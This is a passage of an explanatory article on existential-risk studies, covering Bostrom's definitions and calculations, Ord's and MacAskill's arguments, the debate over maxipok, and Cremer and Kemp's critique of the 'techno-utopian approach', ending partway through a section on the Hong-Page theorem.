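# Critiques of existential-risk studies and its "techno-utopian" framing

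## What existential-risk studies is and how the dispute over it began

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its researchers work on asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, and on the ethical question of how much it matters to prevent the worst outcomes. The field dates from the early 2000s. Its best-known university centres have been in Oxford and Cambridge, and much of its money and many of its recruits have come from effective altruism, a social movement.

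Since about 2021, critics, several of them researchers in the field, have argued that its founders built their own moral outlook into its basic concepts. That outlook includes the hope that technology will carry humanity beyond its biological limits and the moral view that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. The critics say that few people share this outlook, yet it influences which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend. Defenders reply that almost any moral outlook gives strong reasons to prevent human extinction.

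### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

If an asteroid hit the Earth and caused human extinction, that would be an existential catastrophe under every common definition.

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. A worldwide plague that deadly would now kill roughly three to four billion. Researchers call the danger of such an event a global catastrophic risk, but they have no agreed threshold for it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field up to 2020, collects several definitions, some as loose as "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A more exact one requires the death of about 10% of the world's population, now some 800 million people, or comparable damage. The world might recover from such a plague, as Europe did from the Black Death. It would become an existential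 catastrophe only if the survivors later died out or could never rebuild.

Existential risk covers more than the risk of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which most of the field adopted, also includes any outcome that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. A permanent world tyranny could do that, even though it might kill very few people and the population might grow. Much of the later argument stems from the word "potential", since somebody has to decide what humanity's potential is and what would count as losing it.

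### The ideas behind the founding approach

Transhumanism is the view that it is desirable to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for instance by living far longer, thinking better or feeling things that no human can now feel. A transhumanist community formed largely over the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, and Bostrom became one of its leading writers.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, so it implies that creating an additional happy person improves the world. Many philosophers, including some utilitarians, reject this implication. Jan Narveson, for example, argued that making people happy is morally good but making more happy people is morally neutral.

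Expected value is a way to compare choices with uncertain results. To calculate it, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, which is twice as good, by this measure, as saving five people for certain. A very unlikely outcome can therefore dominate a decision if the stakes are large enough. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an immense amount of happiness in return for your wallet. You are almost sure that the stranger is lying, but if the promise is big enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

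Longtermism, in its weaker form, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, though not necessarily the only one. Strong longtermism is the view that, for some important choices, the effects on the far future matter most. Both are based on the idea that future people count as much as present people and that there could be enormously more of them.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape after 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one is. They started with global poverty, but many later concluded that the far future scored higher.

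One can accept any of these ideas and reject the rest. A longtermist may not want a posthuman future, and a person who rejects all of them may still fear extinction for the sake of people now alive. The field's founding work, however, combined several of these ideas, and the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later named the combination the "techno-utopian approach". Part of the dispute is about how far existential-risk research can do without this approach.

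### From a 2002 paper to a public quarrel

People wrote about human extinction long before existential-risk studies existed. In 1826 Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that leaves a single survivor, and after 1945 physicists warned that nuclear weapons might end the species. These writers mostly considered one danger at a time. Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" treated all such dangers as a single class, defined by the loss of humanity's future. Beard and Torres date the start of the field to that paper.

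In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially for three years. It had three salaried researchers besides the director, and some of its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement because its grants were for that subject. A conference and an edited book on global catastrophic risks followed in 2008. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

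The Oxford institute grew quickly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of advanced AI, became a bestseller in 2014. It had about 40 staff just before the Covid pandemic. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history by Sandberg (2024), presents Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) as the culmination of this work and the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. Whether it was the first is debatable, since Rees had published *Our Final Century*, a popular book on threats to civilisation, in 2003. But the political reach of Ord's book was new. A British prime minister quoted it in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, and Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General.

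The best-known critiques came soon afterwards. In "Democratising Risk", published in 2021, Cremer and Kemp called the founding approach elitist and argued for a more democratic field. Woods and Schuster, two scholars from outside the field, published *Calamity Theory* the same year. They describe existential-risk thinking as a mix of utilitarian ethics, statistical risk analysis and "controversially, a transhuman advocacy". The criticism became sharper in 2023, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one bundle, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

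By then the audience for existential-risk studies was far larger than the field itself. That audience grew again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported a surge of public attention to the risk that month.

### Three waves

Histories of the field usually divide it into three waves, a scheme that comes from Beard and Torres. They distinguish the waves by researchers' definitions, motivating values, classifications of risk and methods.

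Transhumanists such as Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky led the first wave, during the 2000s. They wanted the technologies that might lead to a posthuman future but feared that the same technologies could destroy humanity first. They listed risks by cause, traced the events leading from each cause to disaster, and looked for a step that could be prevented.

Effective altruism brought the second wave from about 2009, along with a great deal of money. Transhumanism became less prominent. Researchers now asked where an extra pound or year of work would do the most good. They answered with expected-value calculations and probabilities that expressed their own degrees of belief, even where evidence was thin.

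The third wave began in the later 2010s, as people joined the field from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Many of them had no interest in transhumanism or utilitarianism, and some were hostile to both. They also thought it was a mistake to start with a list of causes. People usually die in earthquakes because they live in weak buildings in places where earthquakes happen, and third-wave researchers apply the same reasoning to the food, trade and political systems on which the whole world depends.

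Beard and Hobson (2024) point out in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which reprints this history, that three of Bostrom's papers, from 2002, 2013 and 2019, can each represent one of the three waves. The peace researcher Noah Taylor used the same scheme in a 2023 book and stressed how strongly first-wave writers expected technology to lead to a posthuman state.

The scheme is useful, with two cautions. First, the waves overlap, and the later ones did not replace the earlier. In 2020, Beard and Torres estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Second, Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe. Beard worked at the Cambridge centre, where much of the third-wave research was done, and Torres later became one of the field's harshest critics and helped coin the TESCREAL label.

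Scholars also disagree about how the field is changing. Beard and Torres described it as maturing as it took in new people. Beard and Hobson note that Cremer and Kemp saw forces keeping it close to the ethics of its founders. If Beard and Torres are right, some of the critics' demands will be met as the field matures, but if Cremer and Kemp are right, meeting those demands would require a change in who holds power in the field.

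### The centres in late 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had stopped it from raising funds or hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by Ough, recounts that a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website on the day it closed.

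In that statement the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg, who worked there for many years, writes more bluntly of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff jokingly measured administrative effort in "Oxfords", each equal to the 308 emails they had read and written to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. The institute was not short of money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, and the hiring freeze left much of that unspent. Sandberg admits that he is not an unbiased witness, and the faculty may well have seen matters differently. Neither the statement nor Sandberg's account connects the closure with the critiques of 2021, and the freeze began before Cremer and Kemp published theirs, so it would be a mistake to read the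 closure as a verdict on the techno-utopian approach.

A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, closed at the end of July 2025. It was founded in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and it produced much of the academic philosophy of longtermism.

The Cambridge centre is now one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute describes the centre's work as studying and reducing dangers that might end in "human extinction or civilisational collapse". That description does not mention humanity's potential. The centre's recent directors have come from outside the founding circle. The historian Matthew Connelly took over in July 2023, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER new Director* (2023). S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI, followed in March 2025,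 as the institute's profile *Sonja Amadae* states. In May 2026 Amadae warned that a new nuclear arms race might be under way (University of Cambridge, *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*).

So the university centre that remains is the one closer to the third wave. The founding approach continues, but much of the work now happens outside universities, where academic critics have less influence over it. The AI governance team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, once the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation. When the institute later closed, it could fairly claim that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits had taken up its questions.

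### The positions and where they part

The critics do not form a single camp. Some want to reform the field and others think it should not exist in anything like its present form. Five questions divide them from the founders and often from one another:

- What should count as an existential catastrophe?
- Is extinction far worse than a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors?
- Does talk of existential threats invite emergency powers?
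- Does safety lie in more technology or in restraint?
- Do the field's members and funders tilt its conclusions?

The table gives each position's main claim and the questions on which it has most to say.

| Position | Main claim | Questions it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Founding case | Extinction, or a permanent loss of potential, would cost humanity a vast and valuable future, so preventing it deserves priority | Definition of catastrophe; badness of extinction; technology or restraint |
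| Democratisers | A small group's values should not settle which risks count for everyone or what to do about them | Definition of catastrophe; emergency powers; members and funders |
| TESCREAL critics | A bundle of related ideologies drives both the fear of advanced AI and the race to build it | Technology or restraint; members and funders |
| Justice critics | Concern for humanity as a whole can hide present injustice and the question of who gets protection | Badness of extinction; members and funders |
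| Decolonial and feminist critics | Conquest and genocide have already ended the worlds of many peoples, and the field's concepts pass over this | Definition of catastrophe; emergency powers |
| Ecological critics | The founding approach gives other species and the living world too little value of their own | Definition of catastrophe; technology or restraint |
| Pluralists | The field needs several value systems, disciplines and methods, and more work on risks that interact or build up slowly | Definition of catastrophe; technology or restraint |

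## The founding case for putting existential catastrophe first

Most arguments for giving existential risk priority go back to three papers that Bostrom published between 2002 and 2013. In them he defined existential risk, estimated what humanity stood to lose and proposed a rule for acting on that estimate. The philosophers Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later based the argument on a wider range of moral views. Since 2025 MacAskill has also criticised part of it.

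### Four ways to lose the future

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car affects one person, who can recover, while genocide destroys one entire people. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade would be "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable did not mean acceptable. He kept the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, meaning that in the worst case they would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

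He then divided existential disasters into four classes. He defined the first as sudden extinction, and the other three by what happens to "posthumanity", a future society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater abilities. In a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", he gave the classes plainer names and redefined all four in terms of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. The table shows how the old and new classes roughly match.

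| 2002 class | What happens | 2013 class | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow form of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal form that it cannot correct |
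| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good |

Permanent stagnation includes both a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds and a comfortable world that always stays near today's level of technology. In one example of flawed realisation, machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich economy with nobody to enjoy it.

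Bostrom used technology as the measure because he thought it limited how much of anything else a civilisation could have. A technologically mature civilisation could get far more out of each unit of matter and energy, and space travel would give it far more of both. Whatever people turn out to value, they could probably have much more of it. He did not think technological maturity was enough, since a mature tyranny could still be a catastrophe. He also argued that because people today may be badly confused about what is valuable, it makes sense to keep humanity alive and capable until it knows better.

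By this yardstick, Bostrom wrote in 2002, a society that failed to develop technology would by definition have suffered an existential disaster, even though technology creates most of the greatest risks on his list. One of his examples of a crunch is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and stops technological progress for ever. The 2013 definitions do not mention posthumans, but he still held that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Much of the later criticism starts from this point.

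Critics also often quote a remark about past disasters from the 2002 paper. Bostrom listed the world wars, the Black Death, smallpox, AIDS and several others, and called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He was arguing that humanity is poorly prepared for existential risks because people learned to cope with ordinary disasters by trial and error, and nobody can learn from extinction afterwards. In the same sentence he called these events tragic for the people they struck, so it would be unfair to conclude that he thought they did not matter. But he added that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. Readers who do not judge disasters by their effect on that total have little reason to accept the comparison.

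### Why safety matters more than speed

A year later, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated the size of the loss. Bostrom began with the energy that stars radiate into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement of the supercluster is delayed.

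Counting simulated minds would make the figure far larger. Bostrom estimated that computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second. He did not insist on these numbers, since his argument required only that they be huge.

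If those lives would be worth living, a utilitarian seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology, but Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more because humanity might never settle space at all. A delay wastes part of the available resources, while extinction wastes all of them. If the resources last for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, which is as bad in expectation as a 1% chance of losing everything. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. No policy could plausibly change the pace of technology by that much. He therefore wrote that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

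Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*. Bostrom used the phrase in his paper's title to mean the loss from delay, which he treats as the smaller problem.

As Bostrom stated, the conclusion assumes that good lives add up, so that more of them make the world better, and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. He thought both assumptions could be relaxed somewhat. The conclusion changes more for a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist but sees no loss if other possible people never do. On that view, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote. Bostrom put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be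 very important but would not dominate other concerns.

He then added that medicine might learn to stop ageing, and that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs below 1%. This possibility gives a person-affecting utilitarian a much stronger reason to prevent extinction, but also a reason to hurry, since people who die of old age first would miss the benefits. So safety clearly takes priority over speed only if the lives of merely possible people count.

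Bostrom had already proposed in 2002 that we should maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this maxipok, offered it as a rule of thumb, and accepted that people have other moral aims. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Extinction remains possible whatever anyone does, so maximin gives no reason to make it less likely, and Bostrom joked that under maximin everyone should start partying. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he gave no date by which it might happen.

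### The calculation of 2013

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains the best-known numbers in the founding case. He first considered the Earth alone. If a billion people can live on it at a time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ more lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, which Bostrom expressed as a hundred times a million lives.

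He then included space settlement and simulated minds, which gave 10⁵² possible lives, and supposed that this figure had only a 1% chance of being right. He asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The arithmetic is:

- Expected number of lives at stake: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- Reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- Expected gain: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

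Bostrom's published figure is a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give a figure ten billion times larger. The error understates his case, so it doesn't weaken his conclusion.

The conclusion depends little on evidence, since an error of ten orders of magnitude would not change it. Nobody could ever check whether a project had changed the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, or whether it had raised or lowered the risk. Bostrom knew that calculations of this kind can go wrong, and had published a short dialogue on the problem, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2009.

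### Ord's broader case

In *The Precipice*, Ord worked with much larger probabilities, estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI that does not share human aims (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty). He gave nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each, and all natural risks together about one in ten thousand. He presented these as personal judgements, each of which could easily be three times too high or too low, and he assumed that humanity would respond to the dangers as they became clearer. If the risk is close to his estimate, a person can think the problem urgent without having any opinion about 10⁵² future lives.

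Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", by which he meant the loss of all the futures still open to humanity. The definition covers extinction, as well as a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. It does not mention technological maturity. Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe first and then take a long time to think about what to do with its future. He did not try to settle which future would be best.

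Ord began his moral case with the people alive now, who would die in an extinction, and with the future that would be lost. He then added arguments that don't depend on adding up future lives. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke had described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Ord drew on this idea to argue that people have duties to the past, both to pass on what earlier generations built and to make up for the wrongs those generations did. He also appealed to civilisational virtue, arguing that if we think of humanity as a single person, its neglect of threats to its survival looks like a lack of prudence and patience. Finally, he argued that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Their extinction would then have cosmic significance, because nothing would be left that could understand the universe or act for moral reasons.

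These arguments should appeal to many people who reject utilitarianism, but they are less useful for deciding how much to spend on existential risk when other causes also need money. A duty to one's ancestors may be real and still weigh less than a duty to a starving neighbour. Ord's case for putting existential risk first therefore still depends heavily on the size of the future.

### Strong longtermism

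Greaves and MacAskill tried to make the argument from the size of the future rigorous. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, presents the argument's basic form: the expected number of future people is enormous, all the consequences of an action matter, and it makes no moral difference when they happen. Its proponents must still show that people today can influence the far future.

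Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, limited their thesis to the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society should spend unrestricted money or which career a person should choose. They argued that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They defined the far future as everything from about a century from now.

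They chose malaria bednets as their benchmark for near-term good. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars would save 250,000 lives. They also listed several scenarios for the far future, from 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years to 10⁴⁵ if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Even in the smallest scenario, a billion dollars would do as much good as the bednets if it lowered the risk of extinction by 2.5 in a billion. They thought that spending on dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and AI could do much better.

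Greaves and MacAskill began with expected value and total utilitarianism to keep the numbers simple, then argued that the result holds under other views about risk, inequality and population. They also defended a version about what people ought to do, which they thought any plausible non-utilitarian morality would support. But they conceded that their argument might depend on one controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. Bostrom's calculation has the same difficulty, with more extreme odds.

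Greaves and Tarsney have since written, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, the view that a few present choices about a small set of risks have great value for the far future. Many longtermists hold the more expansive view that the far future should decide nearly all choices, and would still do so after large investments in reducing those risks. Greaves and Tarsney reached no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible.

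### Second thoughts about maxipok

MacAskill's own revision concerns what longtermists should try to achieve. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, sets out a simple model in which the expected value of the future is the product of two numbers. One is the chance that humanity survives this century without losing almost everything of value. The other is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best that is feasible.

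If the chance of survival is 80% but a surviving humanity can expect only 10% of the best feasible value, raising the quality of the future by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising the chance of survival by one point. MacAskill and Trammell concluded that work on better futures is comparable in priority to work on survival. They said the weakest part of their case is whether anyone can do much to improve the quality of the future. A government can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic by itself, but rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds would probably need international agreement.

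In January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned this into a direct argument against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagined a world in which terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and make the entire future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is therefore 99% of what it could have been without the government, and 95% with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because only the risk of catastrophe counts under that rule.

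Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless. Bostrom had himself written, in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply in this way. MacAskill and Assadi examined three reasons for expecting such a division and found none of them convincing:

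- Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually move towards the best one. But an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, which many happy futures would nearly reach. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad one can be, so futures could still differ enormously.
- The best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. But different groups might divide up space, and only some of them might use their share well.

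MacAskill and Assadi also answered the objection that smaller improvements would fade with time. They argued that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that distant star systems might be so easy to defend that the first division of space would last. They thought a permanent arrangement of this kind was at least as likely this century as extinction. They advised longtermists to work on all "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

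Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed how much this changes. One commenter replied that most permanent settlements with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another complaint was that MacAskill and Assadi attack a precise rule, while Bostrom's original was only a rule of thumb. Both points narrow the disagreement, but they do not remove cases like the world government, where a longtermist has to judge which institutions and values would make the future better. Bostrom and Ord had hoped to leave most of that judgement to later generations.

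## The critique of the "techno-utopian approach" and the call for democracy

Bostrom and Ord wrote on behalf of humanity and wanted to protect its potential. Ord hoped that people would later reflect together on what to do with that potential. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody had asked most of humanity what it wanted. Both worked in the field when they released *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. A revised version appeared as a chapter in Beard and Hobson's anthology (Cremer and Kemp 2024).

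The critics object to vague definitions, methods that study one hazard at a time, and the assumption that nobody can stop a technology. They also warn that fear of extinction could be used to justify emergency powers. But their main argument is that a small group with unusual values should not decide for everyone else which risks are worth running.

### The three pillars

Cremer and Kemp say the founding approach rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together, these form an argument that future lives could be far better (transhumanism), that their absence would be an enormous loss (total utilitarianism), and that preventing this loss takes priority over present needs (strong longtermism).

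The pillars fit together, as Cremer and Kemp say, but they are not equally important. There could still be 10¹⁶ ordinary human lives on Earth without transhumanism, and Greaves and MacAskill's calculation needs only 10¹⁴. Total utilitarianism, or some similar view, is more important, because without it the unborn lives no longer count as a loss and their large number matters very little.

Transhumanism matters more in defining what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a society that died out in a nuclear war and a fair, sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would both have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this strange. They go too far in suggesting that the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent, since two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes without being equally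 bad, although Bostrom's maxipok rule does treat them alike.

Few writers accept all three pillars in full. Cremer and Kemp therefore call the approach an "ideal type", a sociologist's term for a simplified model that real cases resemble to different degrees. They point out that we can call some countries capitalist even though capitalism varies from country to country. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a criticism of the model may not apply to a particular author. For instance, Cremer and Kemp place Ord's *The Precipice* within the approach partly because its last chapter dwells on transhumanist hopes and the settlement of space. Somebody could accept Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and have no interest in that chapter.

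### Does the approach dominate the field?

Cremer (2021) announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She reported that some readers of the drafts had said there was no techno-utopian approach, or that if there was one, it did not dominate.

The paper's evidence that the techno-utopian approach dominates the field comes mostly from citations and popular books. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas that proposed a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp also found techno-utopian ideas in the field's best-known books, including *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and in the essays of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

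The citation figures are weaker evidence than they look. Bostrom's first paper came out sixteen years before the paper it is compared with, and Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect. Scholars also cite a paper to borrow a definition or to criticize it. The books are better evidence, at least of what the public and politicians hear.

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), including Kemp, searched a large database for every document that mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk. They found 3,437, grouped them by how many references they shared, and identified ten clusters of relevant research. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundational and governance papers dominated until 2010, but the work has since spread to AI, climate change, pandemics, food security and other subjects.

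Transhumanism forms its own cluster, but not all the work in it supports transhumanist aims. One paper argues that much longer lives could increase existential risk by straining the environment. Several of the most prolific authors work on how to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. Yet Jehn and colleagues identified the most prominent works as Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that he edited with Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice*.

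So the field still takes much of its vocabulary from its founders, while most of its papers are about other things. Cremer and Kemp have good grounds for calling the approach historically dominant. They also make the stronger claim that it dominates now, which they repeated in 2024. A count of papers only partly supports that claim, though it cannot measure influence over money or policy.

### How many people share these values?

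Cremer and Kemp argue that each of the three pillars is a minority view, so very few people can hold all three. For utilitarianism, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a smaller subset. The figure comes from Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in 99 departments, which they describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023).

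They repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,785 respondents. Of these, 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, and 21% did so without also choosing another theory. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* warn against comparing the main figures with those of 2009, because the later survey covered a different population, so they are not evidence of a rise. Some other questions in the survey are relevant to transhumanism.

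| Question put to philosophers in 2020 | Answer closer to the techno-utopian approach | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which moral theory? | Consequentialism, 31% | Virtue ethics, 37%; deontology, 32% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes, 64% | No, 19% |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes, 45% | No, 41% |
| If a digital copy replaced your brain, would you survive? | Yes, 27% | No, 54% |
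| Would you enter a machine that gave you any experiences you liked? | Yes, 13% | No, 77% |

Deontology judges acts by duties and rights, and virtue ethics by good character. No theory has majority support among the philosophers surveyed, so a field founded on deontology would be unrepresentative too. Their answers on transhumanism are mixed. Most accept some genetic engineering and many would like to live for ever, but few think they could survive as software. That last result matters for Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives, which count simulated minds, although someone could doubt that people would survive uploading and still value new digital people.

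For transhumanism itself, Cremer and Kemp use a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association. Ninety per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covers only members of one association, so it cannot show how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. Cremer and Kemp admit that this is unknown.

Longtermism is more common than they supposed. In *The case for longtermism*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that about 25% of 4,451 participants across four main studies endorsed it. These participants worried more about climate change than others did, and were more supportive of climate justice for disadvantaged people alive today. Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023) had reported a similar share, but noted that the organised movement remains small. In Germany, *Who cares for the future?* (2023) found "significant, but not overwhelming"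 support for putting future generations' needs before the acute needs of present citizens. Richer and more educated people were more supportive on average.

The claim that future generations matter a great deal is much weaker than the claim that their interests should usually decide how a society spends its spare money. Fewer people must accept all three pillars than accept any one of them. If a quarter of people held each view, and the views were unrelated, one person in 64 would hold all three. The views probably go together more often than that, but Cremer and Kemp are very likely right that only a minority holds all three.

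### What a minority view can and cannot justify

None of this affects whether the package is true, as Cremer and Kemp themselves say. Opponents of slavery were right even when they were a small minority in many societies.

The argument is about what people are entitled to do with a view that most others reject and that might be wrong. A doctor who knows the best treatment still needs the patient's consent. Decisions about existential risk affect eight billion people, who must all live with the same choice, so individual consent is impossible and some collective procedure has to replace it.

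Philosophers have suggested another way to respect disagreement, which is to weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and then combine their verdicts. Cremer and Kemp reply that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the other theories, and so determine most decisions, once the future population is large. If the theory has only a 1% chance of being right, but 10¹⁶ lives are at stake under it, the weighted stake is still 10¹⁴ lives, over ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

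Cremer and Kemp think the field's ambitions go beyond writing papers and leaving the decisions to elected politicians. They mention the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that passes advice from existential-risk scholars to the British government. They also borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By that definition, the field looks elite to the extent that it has power, since Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of its publications and that about three-quarters of all authors are men.

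Cremer and Kemp's first reason for democracy is that avoiding extinction and choosing a future are joint projects of the whole species, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument for doing so. This is persuasive, but it does not settle who should vote on what. If American voters decided how much risk to accept from a new weapon, for example, they would also be deciding for everyone else.

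### The Hong-Page theorem

The second reason is that diverse groups reach better answers. Cremer and Kemp rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with a small example. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cal, each take a starting solution and either improve it or leave it alone.

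| Starting solution | Ana's result | Ben's result | Cal's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

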